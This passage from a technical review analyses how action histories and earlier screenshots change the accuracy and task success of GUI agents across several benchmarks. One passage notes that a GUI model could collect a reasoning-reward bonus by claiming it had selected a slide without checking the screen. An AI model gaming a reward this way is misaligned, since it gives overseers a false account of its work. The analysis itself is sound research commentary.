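| Test | No history | Textual history | Interleaved history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl-Low | 85.71% | 87.69% | 87.20% |
| AndroidControl-High | 41.78% | 43.16% | 42.97% |
| GUI-Odyssey | 84.57% | 86.75% | 87.02% |
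| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 57.5% | 58.9% | 58.9% |

History raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. On AndroidControl-Low and GUI-Odyssey, which provide an instruction for each step, textual history reduced misses by about 14%.

Training on recordings from the same collections as the tests helped Aria-UI more than action history did. This training raised its score by 6 points on AndroidControl-Low, from 79.70%, and by 20 points on GUI-Odyssey, from 64.81%, while history added about 2 points.

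Adding the earlier screenshot to the text made almost no difference. The textual and interleaved variants scored within half a point of each other on every test, and neither was consistently ahead. One old screenshot may add little when the instruction already names the target.

On AndroidControl-High, GPT-4o writes the instructions. Accuracy without history is 44 points lower than on AndroidControl-Low, mostly because GPT-4o's instructions often refer to a different element from the one in the recording. The gain from history is also smaller, at 1.4 points.

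A rough calculation suggests that most of this smaller gain comes from Aria-UI locating elements more accurately. Accuracy without history would be the reported 42% if GPT-4o described the recorded element in 49% of cases and Aria-UI then found it as often as it does on AndroidControl-Low. Raising Aria-UI's accuracy to the level it reaches with textual history would add about 1.0 point. That leaves 0.4 points for cases in which the history helped Aria-UI overcome a bad instruction, too small a difference to interpret.

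### Other possible reasons for the gain

The prompt for the history variants includes the overall task as well as the earlier actions, while the ordinary single-screenshot prompt includes neither. If the instruction is "open the settings", knowing that the task concerns notifications might help the model choose between two gear icons even without a list of earlier actions. The results don't show how much the task description contributed.

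It is also unclear whether all three variants used the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Yang and colleagues present the variants as different inputs to Aria-UI, which suggests a single model. But they later released two sets of weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. One is a separate "context-aware" version, which they say in their release notes typically does better on live tasks. If the scores without history came from the base version, part of the gain could come from the second phase of training.

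In the table, the scores without history on the phone benchmarks AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey come from a model that had trained on recordings from those collections. Neither collection is in the paper's list of single-screenshot training data, so the model had probably gone through the second phase, or a version of it without histories. The same inference isn't possible for Multimodal-Mind2Web, because Aria-UI didn't train on that benchmark's recordings.

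Even with shared weights, the comparison wouldn't be perfectly fair. Most examples in the second phase contained a history, so a model trained on them might do slightly worse without one just because the prompt looked unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The overall gain is unlikely to be pure chance, since the results consistently favor history, but the small differences between textual and interleaved history could easily be noise.

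A stronger test would keep the weights and the task description the same and replace the real history with one from an unrelated task. If accuracy fell to the level without history, the gain would come from the content of the history.

### Whole recorded tasks and the product rule

Yang and colleagues also report a task success rate for the recorded phone tasks. On GUI-Odyssey, it rose from 31.87% without history to 36.47% with textual history and 37.30% with interleaved history. A 2.5-point increase in element accuracy accompanied a 5.4-point increase in task success.

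The paper never defines task success. Because these tests are offline, it presumably means that the model matched the recording at every step that counts. The product rule gives a way to work out which steps count. The table's fourth column shows the task success it predicts if every step needs a correct click.

| Test, average steps | History | Element accuracy | If every step is a click | Reported task success | Clicks implied |
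|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl-Low, 5.5 | None | 85.71% | 43% | 66.30% | 2.7 |
| AndroidControl-Low, 5.5 | Textual | 87.69% | 49% | 67.33% | 3.0 |
| AndroidControl-High, 5.5 | None | 41.78% | 0.8% | 9.97% | 2.6 |
| AndroidControl-High, 5.5 | Textual | 43.16% | 1.0% | 10.17% | 2.7 |
| GUI-Odyssey, 15.4 | None | 84.57% | 8% | 31.87% | 6.8 |
| GUI-Odyssey, 15.4 | Interleaved | 87.02% | 12% | 37.30% | 7.1 |

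The reported rates are far above the predictions. The last column shows how many clicks per task would make the rule match the reported rate. This number is about half the number of steps in each case. In Li and colleagues' tests of GoClick, about 56% of AndroidControl steps required finding an element, which would be about 3 clicks per task. Yang and colleagues' task success rate therefore probably counts only the clicks and treats swipes, typing and other actions as correct.

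The AndroidControl-High results support this interpretation. On that benchmark, GPT-4o has to choose the swipes and typing as well as the clicks. If wrong swipes and typing counted, task success should be lower than the clicks alone would predict, but the implied number of clicks is almost the same as on AndroidControl-Low.

For GUI-Odyssey, the product rule also estimates the gain from history well. With 6.8 clicks per task, it predicts that interleaved history would raise task success to 38.7%, slightly more than the reported 37.30%. It does worse on AndroidControl-Low, where it predicts a gain of 4.2 points from textual history but the reported gain is 1.0. Many of the additional hits there may have been in tasks that contained another miss.

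*History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a cleaner check. The researchers recorded and annotated 415 tasks in small programs that run inside the Chinese payment app Alipay. Clicking is the only action, so swipes and typing don't complicate the calculation. The table compares the product rule with the results of their model, HAR-GUI-3B.

| Type of task | Average steps | Step success | Product rule | Reported task success |
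|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaway food | 10.11 | 82.76% | 15% | 24.30% |
| Restaurants | 9.49 | 77.69% | 9% | 11.76% |
| Finance | 4.82 | 76.50% | 28% | 35.60% |
| Insurance | 4.98 | 69.19% | 16% | 21.78% |

The model completed more tasks than the rule predicts in all four categories, probably because errors cluster in the longer or harder tasks. In a live test, the model might also have repaired some of its mistakes, but it can't do that with recorded screens.

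### Every history in these tests is clean

Suppose the grounding model misses slide 2 at step 1 in an offline version of the slide transition example. At step 4, slide 2 is selected anyway and the history accurately lists three successful actions, because the screen and the history both come from the recording.

The element accuracies in the Aria-UI table therefore measure how well the model clicks when every earlier step was correct, so they can't show whether history stops an error from spreading or breaks an action loop.

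The effect of history could be larger in live use if a record of a failed attempt prompts the model to try somewhere else, or smaller if a missed click is recorded as a success.

### Six more tasks on AndroidWorld

Yang and colleagues also ran a live test on AndroidWorld, with GPT-4o as the planner. Aria-UI completed 39.7% of tasks without history and 44.8% with textual history. The gain is 5.1 percentage points, or six more of the benchmark's 116 tasks (52 instead of 46). The 12.8% margin given in the paper is the gain relative to the score without history.

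A difference of six tasks is weak evidence. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points, which is larger than the difference. Using the same tasks for both variants probably reduces the noise, but only repeated runs would show by how much. The uncertainty about shared weights also applies here. AndroidWorld is one of the two benchmarks the release notes name when recommending the context-aware version.

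If the gain is real, Aria-UI benefited from the action history even though the planner already had access to it. Yang and colleagues' diagram of the system shows the planner receiving the task, the screenshots and the earlier actions before it writes an instruction. The history may have helped Aria-UI interpret incomplete instructions.

The paper has no AndroidWorld result for interleaved history, so it can't show whether old screenshots help in live use. Later live tests compare textual and screenshot history directly. On OSWorld, Aria-UI with textual history and GPT-4o completed 15.15% of tasks, but there is no result without history. Current agents score far higher, so a gain measured with this combination may not carry over to them.

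### Choosing the next action

Several later studies give the model only the overall task, so it must decide what to do as well as where to click. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest comparison of this kind in *Less is More: Empowering GUI Agent with Context-Aware Simplification*, which introduced an agent called SimpAgent. In a pilot experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on Android in the Wild and varied its input.

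| Input | Tokens | Step success |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 327 | 62.5% |
| Current screen and four earlier actions | 408 | 66.0% |
| Current screen and four earlier actions with their screenshots | 1,551 | 69.0% |
| Half of the current screen and four earlier actions | 408 | 68.8% |

Four lines of text history raised step success by 3.5 points with little extra computation. Adding the four screenshots raised it by another 3.0 points but required 4.4 times as much computation. The current screen was by far the most important input, since the model chose the right action in more than 60% of cases without any history.

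The last row of the table shows that removing irrelevant parts of the current screen can help almost as much as adding old screenshots. But Chen and colleagues always kept the half that contained the correct click, which removed distracting elements and also revealed roughly where the answer was. The 68.8% therefore isn't a fair measure of what an agent could achieve.

They then got a similar benefit without revealing the answer by covering random parts of the current screenshot during training, sometimes as much as half of it. At test time the model saw the whole screen. This raised step success from 69.0% to 71.5% on Android in the Wild and from 74.9% to 77.4% on GUI-Odyssey. Learning to ignore clutter on the current screen therefore helped about as much as adding four old screenshots did in the pilot.

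The value of old screenshots varied widely between tests. The table compares the same base model fine-tuned with earlier actions alone and with both earlier actions and earlier screenshots.

| Test | Actions only | Actions and screenshots | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 66.0% | 69.0% | 3.0 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 69.0% | 74.9% | 5.9 |
| AndroidControl-High | 67.8% | 68.4% | 0.6 |
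| Mind2Web, new tasks | 45.0% | 46.7% | 1.7 |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 40.9% | 42.2% | 1.3 |
| Mind2Web, new subject areas | 40.5% | 44.6% | 4.1 |

The gain was largest on GUI-Odyssey, perhaps because its long tasks across several apps often require information that is no longer on the screen. Old screenshots made little difference on the shorter tasks in AndroidControl.

GUI-Odyssey also gives the best indication that locating an element and choosing the next action are separate problems. Old screenshots raised step success there by 5.9 points when the model had to choose its own action. In Yang and colleagues' tests, where each instruction described the target, adding an old screenshot to the text raised element accuracy by only 0.3 points. The two studies used different models and different numbers of screenshots, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is what one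 would expect if old screenshots mainly help an agent choose its next action.

*ShowUI* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already alternated screenshots with actions in this way, because neither alone shows both what the screen looked like and what the agent did. Adding screenshots to an action-only history raised step success on Android in the Wild from 68.3% to 70.0% and element accuracy on Mind2Web by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that screenshots matter less on the web because a task often stays on one website whose pages look alike. In live tests on MiniWob, a set of simple web tasks, adding screenshots raised the score from 70.4 to 71.5.

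"Element accuracy" in the Mind2Web results combines choosing the right element with locating it, because the model has to decide from the task description which element to use. The grounding score that Chen and colleagues report for AndroidControl-High also combines the two. It rose from 72.2% to 72.9% when they added earlier screenshots.

### Which parts of the history the model uses

A fixed history window may suit some steps better than others. In *HiconAgent*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt steps from its training set with a history of zero, one or two earlier steps. They compared the average reward over eight attempts at each length, with higher rewards for choosing the right type of action and clicking closer to the target. The best length varied between steps, and the model did worse on some steps with more history.

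The experiment probably exaggerates how much the best length varies. If a model gets a step right half the time, its success rate over eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so one length will often look better than another by chance. Zhou and colleagues excluded steps where the average rewards differed by less than 0.05, but that margin is too small to remove this noise.

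They also trained the model with histories of different lengths, gradually shifting towards the full two steps. This raised step success by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three benchmarks compared with always using two steps. An even mix of lengths throughout training was slightly worse than a fixed history on AndroidControl, at 50.53% compared with 51.03%. Varying the length seems to help a little, but only if the model also gets enough training with the history length it will receive in use.

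Zhou and colleagues also looked at how information from the history moves through the model, which processes its input in a series of 36 layers. They removed the tokens for past actions, past screenshots or both after a chosen layer, then measured step success on AndroidControl. In the first 12 layers, removing the actions lowered step success much more than removing the screenshots. From layer 24 onwards, removing either made almost no difference.

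However, Zhou and colleagues found that past actions without the old screenshots gave limited benefit. Their explanation is that the early layers transfer useful visual information from each screenshot to the text of the action beside it, and later layers read that text. An action such as "click (512, 742)" means little unless the model has seen what was at those coordinates.

The base model's step success fell from 52.29% with the full history to 47.34% when the researchers removed past screenshots after layer 6. They then trained a version that dropped the screenshots at that layer to imitate one that kept them, and it reached 52.40%. That version had received extra training, so the recovery isn't entirely due to better use of the history, but the result suggests that the text of past actions can carry much of what the model needs from old screens.

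Chen and colleagues had found something similar with SimpAgent. Dropping old screenshots after an early layer of the model lowered scores by 1.7 points on Android in the Wild and 3.1 on GUI-Odyssey. Training the version with dropped screenshots to match the full one reduced those losses to 0.1 and 1.2 points.

The examples in *HiconAgent* mostly concern choosing an action. In one, an agent booking a flight has to enter the departure city. The version trained to use history types "Delhi", while the base model types the destination, "Brussels". Both may have found the text box without difficulty. Across AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, the improvement was especially large for recognising that a task was finished, which also doesn't require locating an element.

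### Learning from whole tasks can weaken grounding

To use history, a model has to train on sequences of steps, and that can make it worse at finding elements. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw this when they developed HAR-GUI-3B. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, about interfaces in general, including how to find elements. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and receives rewards for good ones. When they used only multi-step tasks for the reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on ScreenSpot fell.

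The researchers therefore mixed the two kinds of training in the final stage, using 15,000 grounding examples and 15,000 steps from multi-step tasks that the model had previously got wrong. The resulting model scored 83.3% on ScreenSpot. The researchers report that mixed training improved both skills more than training them one after the other.

Yang and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with Aria-UI by adding single-screenshot examples to its second phase. Lin and colleagues found no loss in ShowUI, which scored 74.9% on ScreenSpot after training on grounding data alone and 75.1% after they added multi-step tasks. They attribute this to a sampling method that kept the types of data balanced. Training on whole tasks therefore doesn't have to weaken grounding, although retrieving old screenshots during a task can still reduce accuracy in a different way.

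Wang and colleagues' main concern was that models often ignore the history they receive. Their agents had a textual action history, but the reasoning they wrote before each action frequently treated the current screen as if nothing had come before it. The researchers therefore had a teacher model write hints about past mistakes, and added a small reward for reasoning that mentioned earlier steps:

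$$\text{reward} = \text{format} \times (\text{action} + 0.2 \times \text{memory})$$

The format and memory terms are each 0 or 1. The action term is larger for correct actions, and for clicks it also depends on the distance from the target. For the memory term, another language model checks whether the reasoning mentions the history. The 0.2 keeps this bonus small, so that choosing the right action adds more to the reward than mentioning the history.

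After further training on each benchmark, HAR-GUI-3B had higher step success than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model it was built from. It scored 62.31% compared with 46.14% on GUI-Odyssey, and 70.2% compared with 65.4% on Android in the Wild. These gains can't be credited to history alone, because HAR-GUI-3B had also learned from large amounts of additional interface data, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with the same model without a history. The study also doesn't show that history helps a model locate a named element.

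Just telling the model in its prompt to pay attention to history didn't work. With otherwise ordinary training, the model could perform worse than it did without the instruction. The researchers' reward may have a related weakness, because it checks whether the reasoning includes earlier steps, not whether the model has understood their results. A model could earn the bonus by writing "I have already selected slide 2" without checking the screen to see whether that was true.

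## Live tests of how much history to keep and in what form

In live tests, an agent's history consists of its own actions, including any missed clicks it recorded as successes. Aria-UI's live comparison on AndroidWorld covered only textual history, but later studies varied the screenshots, the text or both. They found that adding old screenshots can barely change task success or raise it by ten points.

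### Screenshots and text in BlueLM-GUI

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han et al., 2026) compared text and screenshot history in one agent. The agent, from the phone maker vivo, operates real apps on phones. At each step it writes its reasoning, a summary of its progress and one action. The final version receives all of this text from earlier steps but only the five most recent screenshots.

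The researchers ran three separate comparisons because testing every form of history on the same baseline would have required too much training and evaluation. The two setups in each comparison differed only in their history.

| Starting input | Added history | Gain in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen | Four earlier screens | 1.1 points |
| Five screens | Summaries of earlier steps | 2.8 points |
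| Five screens and summaries | Reasoning and actions from earlier steps | 2.7 points |

The pairs have different baselines, so the gains can't be added up to 6.6 points or strictly ranked. The researchers warn against comparing across pairs, but they also conclude that text is more useful than screenshots, which requires such a comparison. They argue that an agent needs to know how far the task has gone and what it has already tried, and that this is hard to work out from pixels.

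The order of the additions may also matter. The model received old screenshots when it had no text, and text only when it already had five screenshots. In *HiconAgent*, past actions were of limited use without the screenshots they referred to, so summaries might help less with a single screenshot than with five. None of the three pairs tests summaries with a single screenshot.

All three gains are small. The account of these comparisons omits the benchmark and the number of runs per setting. On 150 tasks, the size of vivo's main benchmark, a gain of 1.1 points would mean fewer than two more tasks completed, and 2.8 points would mean about four. Reinforcement learning on live devices had a larger effect, raising success on MobileGUI-VBench-Basic, vivo's easier benchmark, from 74.9% to 82.0%. The same method applied to recorded runs resulted in 73.9%.

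### Accurate on single screens, but lost in tasks

BlueLM-GUI started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general vision-language model that was already good at finding elements. The table shows how its scores changed with training.

| Training | ScreenSpot-ZH | ScreenSpot-v2 | Tasks completed, MobileGUI-VBench-Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.48% | 94.34% | 36.6% |
| Expert-verified runs | 96.48% | 93.08% | 64.1% |
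| A larger, less carefully checked dataset, then expert-verified runs | 96.13% | 91.90% | 70.8% |

Task success almost doubled while accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell by 2.4 points. Under the product rule, success would have fallen from 56% to 43% if every task took ten clicks and any missed click made the task fail. Most of the benchmark's tasks need ten steps or fewer, so the untrained model failed more tasks than its grounding errors alone would explain.

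The researchers say the untrained model had not learned to identify the available actions, follow how one step led to the next or track the task's progress. History can help with the last two. But the result doesn't prove that clicking was unimportant, because buttons in vivo's live apps may be harder to hit than those in ScreenSpot.

A change in the training mix supports the same conclusion. When the researchers cut the single-screen data and used more recorded tasks, success rose from 70.8% to 71.9%, although accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell again, to 90.41%.

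### Agents that gained from a few old screenshots

On desktops and websites, a few old screenshots have sometimes helped much more. In *REVISION*, Abaskohi, He and colleagues (2026) ran several existing agents with one, three or five screenshots, including the current one. Every agent also received the full text of its earlier reasoning and actions, so only the number of screenshots varied. The table shows task success rates with a limit of 100 steps, averaged over three runs. WebTailBench has 609 web tasks.

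| Agent | OSWorld: 1, 3 and 5 screenshots | WebTailBench: 1, 3 and 5 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 26.0%, 32.2%, 32.5% | 32.4%, 36.2%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.9%, 34.8%, 35.3% | 32.8%, 36.6%, 37.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.0%, 38.6%, 39.2% | 39.2%, 44.3%, 44.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.0%, 42.4%, 42.5% | 41.9%, 46.8%, 47.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.1%, 28.5%, 28.8% | 20.4%, 22.2%, 26.8% |

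Going from one screenshot to three raised every agent's success by 0.9 to 7.6 points. Going from three to five changed success by less than a point, within the usual variation between runs, in nine of the ten cases. The exception was UI-TARS-1.5-7B on WebTailBench, where GPT-4o judged the results.

Two old screenshots improved OpenCUA's OSWorld score by 6.2 points even though the model already had a complete written record, so text doesn't always make old screenshots redundant. The gain didn't depend on long tasks, since OpenCUA's success rate rose from 23.8% to 30.5% with a limit of 15 steps.

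One possible reason is that a single earlier screenshot lets an agent check its last action. If a click on "Save" misses, the text history still records it as done, but the agent can compare the previous screenshot with the current one and see that nothing changed. Older screenshots don't help with that check, which would fit the small gain from three to five. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

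### One screenshot or four in CUA-Lite

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared one screenshot with four in *CUA-Lite*, an open platform for training and testing computer-use agents. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and kept the full text history in both cases. They also fine-tuned the model on successful runs by GPT-5.5 and repeated the comparison. Each score is the mean of three runs, and the arrows show the change from one screenshot to four.

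| Version of the model | Desktop, 332 tasks | Web, 128 tasks | Phone, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 14.9% → 25.0% | 4.4% → 8.3% | 14.6% → 15.2% |
| Original, with reasoning | 22.6% → 25.9% | 14.8% → 13.5% | 13.9% → 16.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoning | 36.9% → 40.2% | 60.0% → 59.6% | 26.8% → 27.2% |

The researchers conclude that the latest screenshot alone does about as well as four. This is fair for the fine-tuned model on websites and phones, but on desktops four screenshots added at least 3.3 points in every version.

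The largest gain, 10.1 points, came when the model didn't write out its reasoning. An agent that writes out its reasoning often describes what it sees, so its text history may preserve some of what was on earlier screens. Without that text, the screenshots are the only record. The web results fit this explanation, since four screenshots helped only the version without reasoning, but on phones the original model gained more with reasoning than without it.

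The test may also understate the value of four screenshots. In CUA-Lite's usual setup for Qwen3.5, the agent discards the previous four screenshots when a fifth arrives. It therefore has between one and four screenshots, or about two and a half on average in a long task. If the comparison used this setup, the agent often had fewer than four.

Sharper screenshots helped the fine-tuned model more than additional screenshots did. The desktop scores in the table are for screenshots of 1280 by 720 pixels. The fine-tuned model completed 44.8% of tasks with a single 1920 by 1080 screenshot, compared with 40.2% with four of the smaller ones, even though the four contain 78% more pixels in total. The original model without reasoning did slightly better with the four smaller screenshots, at 25.0% against 22.6%.

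Higher resolution makes small targets larger in pixels, so some of this gain may come from more accurate clicks. It also makes text easier to read, which could improve planning. The result still gives developers with a limited image budget a reason to try one high-resolution screenshot before adding several low-resolution ones.

### Repeated patches as an explanation

Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that old screenshots often add little because much of each screenshot repeats the one before. A vision-language model divides each screenshot into small square patches and turns them into tokens. When an agent opens a menu, the patches under the menu change, but most of the screen stays the same. Across eight benchmarks, an average of 45.4% of patches repeated from one screenshot to the next, ranging from 36.4% on GUIAct's web and phone tasks to 56.2% on OSWorld.

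Their method, ReVision, removes the repeated patches:

1. The oldest screenshot in the history window stays complete.
2. For each later screenshot, a small neural network compares every patch with the patch at the same position in the screenshot before it.
3. If the network judges that the patch shows nothing new, ReVision drops it.
4. The remaining patches keep their original position labels, so a button in the top right corner still counts as being there. This matters for an agent that has to output coordinates.
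5. The vision-language model trains on these incomplete screenshots and learns to take the missing parts from earlier ones.

The researchers trained the small network using OmniParserV2, a program that divides a screenshot into regions such as buttons and text. Comparing raw pixels worked badly because a moving cursor or slight differences in how the screen was drawn could make an unchanged region look new.

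ReVision also removes patches from the current screenshot. In the slide transition example, suppose the first click missed and slide 1 is still selected. The highlight around slide 1 hasn't changed since the start, so it may remain only in the oldest screenshot. The panel with the Fade option is new, so its patches would be kept when it first appears. The agent could still find Fade on the current screen, but it would have to look back at the earlier screenshot to see which slide was selected.

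Keeping the current screenshot complete and removing patches only from older ones gave worse results with five or nine screenshots, although it seems safer for grounding. With nine, OSWorld success was 27.8%, compared with 38.4% for the standard method. The researchers suggest that a complete final screenshot lets the model ignore its history.

With five screenshots, ReVision cut tokens by an average of 46% and reportedly raised success by 3 points, though the detailed results show an average gain closer to 2.4. The table compares complete screenshots with filtered ones, again averaged over three runs. AgentNetBench is an offline test, so its scores measure individual actions, not completed tasks.

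| Screenshots kept | OSWorld, complete → filtered | WebTailBench, complete → filtered | AgentNetBench, complete → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.2% → 30.5% | 36.3% → 35.2% | 72.0% → 70.7% |
| 5 | 32.3% → 34.0% | 36.0% → 40.2% | 72.5% → 73.8% |
| 9 | 29.4% → 38.4% | 35.1% → 48.9% | 72.5% → 77.1% |

Filtering slightly lowered success with three screenshots, but raised it with five and raised it much more with nine. Performance peaked at about seven complete screenshots and then declined, whereas it kept rising until about eleven when the screenshots were filtered. On OSWorld, nine filtered screenshots used about 10,200 tokens per step, fewer than the 15,100 for five complete ones.

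The comparison may favour ReVision. The version with complete screenshots had the same training setup, and the researchers say they switched off filtering only for testing. If so, the model was trained on filtered screenshots but tested on complete ones. This probably mattered little with five screenshots, because OpenCUA, which trained on complete screenshots, scored almost the same on OSWorld (32.5% against 32.3%). There is no similar check with nine screenshots, where the advantage of filtering is greatest.

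Saving tokens doesn't improve success by itself. A simpler filter that dropped patches with nearly identical internal representations removed about half of the tokens on OSWorld and left success at 32.1%. Randomly dropping half of the patches lowered it to 27.8%.

The researchers report that performance levels off when the input reaches about 23,000 tokens, however many screenshots it contains. Their own token counts fit this poorly. The filtered version levelled off at eleven screenshots, which would take about 12,000 tokens at the per-screenshot rate in their OSWorld results, or roughly half the reported limit.

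Repetition also doesn't explain why different studies found different gains. Phone screenshots had less repetition than desktop ones, with 38.2% of patches repeated on AndroidWorld, so old screenshots should help most on phones if repetition were the main problem. But in CUA-Lite they helped most on desktops, and in BlueLM-GUI, a phone agent, four old screenshots added only 1.1 points. Phone tasks may depend less on earlier screens, perhaps because they are usually shorter.

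Training may explain more of the disagreement. A ReVision model trained with three screenshots completed 30.5% of OSWorld tasks when given three and 29.1% when given five. One trained with five completed 34.0% when given five. An existing agent may gain little from extra screenshots because it has never learned to use them. This could also be why going from one screenshot to three affected OpenCUA and Qwen3-VL-8B so differently.

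### From three screenshots to twenty

The number of screenshots that agents keep has grown. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GUI-Owl for phones and computers. GUI-Owl typically keeps only the latest one to three screenshots, to save memory and time. At each step it writes out its reasoning, a short conclusion and an action, but only the conclusion goes into the history.

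GUI-Owl writes that conclusion before it sees the result of the action, so a missed click can go into the history as a success. Mobile-Agent-v3, a larger system built around GUI-Owl, reduces this risk by using one agent to compare the screens before and after each action and another to take notes only when the action succeeded. It completed 73.3% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 66.4% for GUI-Owl alone. Mobile-Agent-v3 also adds a separate planner, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the notes.

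CUA-Lite's evaluations follow each model's own release. The specialised agents kept three to five screenshots, the Qwen models kept up to four, and the Claude and GPT models kept all of them. The Claude and GPT models also scored highest on nearly every benchmark, but they differ from the other models in too many ways for their scores to be evidence about the best history length.

*Qwen-CUA* keeps at most 20 screenshots. When the 21st arrives, it replaces the oldest ten with a fixed text placeholder but keeps the reasoning and actions from those steps in the input. This leaves 11 screenshots, and the process repeats when the count next exceeds 20. The method doesn't need an extra model to write summaries.

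Qwen-CUA removes ten screenshots at once, which makes caching work better. A cache can reuse the previous input only up to the first change. An agent that drops its oldest screenshot at every step changes the early part of its input, so the model has to process most of the history again each time. Qwen-CUA changes that part only once every ten steps.

Its reinforcement learning uses the same placeholders, so the model trains on the kind of history it will have in use. That should help it avoid the mismatch that hurt ReVision when the number of screenshots changed after training.

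Qwen-CUA's runs on OSWorld-Verified are short, so it rarely has to replace any screenshots, but by the end of a typical run on OSWorld 2.0, most of them are gone. Hu and colleagues found a median of 17 steps between a mistake and the first point at which it could be recognised. After the first 20 steps, Qwen-CUA still has the screenshot from 17 steps earlier at only three of every ten steps, and otherwise has to rely on what it wrote at the time.

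Qwen-CUA's higher scores than its predecessor's don't show that 20 screenshots are better than five, because its training data and tasks changed as well.

### Better clicks or better decisions

These live tests measure task success, but none reports how often the agent clicked the element it intended to. Task success can rise because the agent clicks more accurately, remembers which steps it has finished, or notices that a page hasn't changed.

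Only Abaskohi and colleagues report clicks separately, and only on the offline AgentNetBench. The benchmark's "coordinate" score covers actions that need a screen position, such as clicks, and its "content" score covers actions such as typing. The table shows how both scores changed with the number of complete screenshots.

| Agent | Coordinate actions: 1, 3 and 5 screenshots | Content actions: 1, 3 and 5 screenshots |
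|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 72.0%, 75.8%, 76.1% | 55.6%, 59.4%, 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4%, 74.6%, 75.2% | 54.9%, 58.8%, 59.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 70.4%, 71.8%, 72.3% | 52.3%, 53.8%, 54.5% |

Typing improved by at least as many points as clicking did, and by more than twice as many in Qwen3-VL-8B. Typing doesn't require precise aim, so most of its improvement must come from better decisions about what to type and when. Better decisions probably also explain many of the extra correct clicks, because the agent has to choose the element as well as locate it.

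ReVision's results on single screens also suggest that better decisions account for most of the gain in task success. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on whole tasks raised its success rate on OSWorld with five screenshots from 3.5% to 34.0%. Its accuracy at finding a named element on a single screen, measured on OSWorld-G, was 31.3% before the training and 31.1% after.

That grounding test contained no history, so old screenshots might still help the model aim its clicks during a task. Researchers could check this in a live test by having the agent name its target before each click, then recording whether the click landed on that element. If a longer history raised task success but left this hit rate unchanged, the gain would have come from better decisions or from noticing and repairing more misses.

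## When earlier actions and screenshots mislead the agent

More screenshots raised task success in most of the live tests, but average success can rise even when the screenshots cause new mistakes. An agent might finish some tasks because it keeps better track of its progress, and fail others because an old screenshot leads it to click in the wrong place. To find such failures, researchers have to sort failures by type, with and without the extra screenshots.

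### Screenshots from other tasks

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. The researchers gave the agent full screenshots of other tasks, taken from stored runs in AgentNet, a collection of recorded computer tasks. The agent already had a few recent screenshots from its own task, so the study measures the effect of adding these examples to a short interaction history, not the effect of the history itself.

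A screenshot from another task may mislead grounding by showing the right button in a different place, because the window was a different size or a panel was closed. Earlier screenshots from the current task usually have the same layout as the current screen.

A judge model built on OpenAI's Codex read the failed runs and looked for four types of failure. The first is a wrong decision, such as misunderstanding the task or declaring it complete too early. The second is misreading the screen, such as believing that a dialog is open when it isn't. The third is failing to find a hidden command, such as an entry in a closed menu. The fourth is a grounding error, which the judge recorded only if the agent's reasoning named the right target but its click missed. The last two rows of the table show a partial and a full version of AGMem, the paper's remedy.

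| Added material | Task success | Wrong decision | Misread screen | Hidden command | Grounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

The failure rates are shares of all tasks, including completed ones. One run can have several labels, and the average failed run in the first row has about three.

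With full screenshots, the number of tasks containing a grounding error rose from 87 to 114. Judging by the percentages, each task appears to have been run once, so the difference between two rows has a standard error of almost 4 points. The 8.6-point rise in grounding errors is therefore probably real, but the 3.5-point fall in misreading and the 2.1-point gain in task success could easily be due to chance.

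An agent can make more grounding errors without its aim getting worse, because a failure only counts as a grounding error if the agent chose the right target. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to add the Dissolve transition to the first slide of a presentation. Without stored screenshots, it guesses a route through the Slide menu. With full screenshots, it chooses the correct sidebar icon but clicks in the wrong place. The failure is now a grounding error instead of a wrong decision, and the agent is arguably closer to success. The study counts tasks rather than misses per click at a correct target, so it doesn't show whether the agent's aim got worse.

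The judge also had a fifth label, for agents that copy irrelevant details from a stored example. The judge's instructions describe an agent that keeps opening Visual Studio Code during a LibreOffice task. The paper names such copying as a side effect of full screenshots, but its results table omits the label.

Without stored screenshots, the same agent made grounding errors in 70.0% of tasks on WebForge, a live web benchmark, compared with 27.5% on OSWorld. The researchers attribute the difference to the small, tightly packed targets on web pages. They tested only 50 WebForge tasks, and the agent completed just one whether or not it had stored screenshots, so other problems were probably enough to make most tasks fail. On the offline AgentNetBench, the judge labelled single actions instead of whole tasks, and the most common failure was misreading the screen, at 45.1%. The AgentNetBench rates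 are generally lower, but they aren't comparable with the other two because an agent has more chances to make an error over a whole task.

### Keeping only the part of the screen that changed

AGMem, short for Action-Grounded Visual Memory, replaces the full screenshots with small crops:

1. A program compares the screenshots before and after a stored action and marks the pixels that changed.
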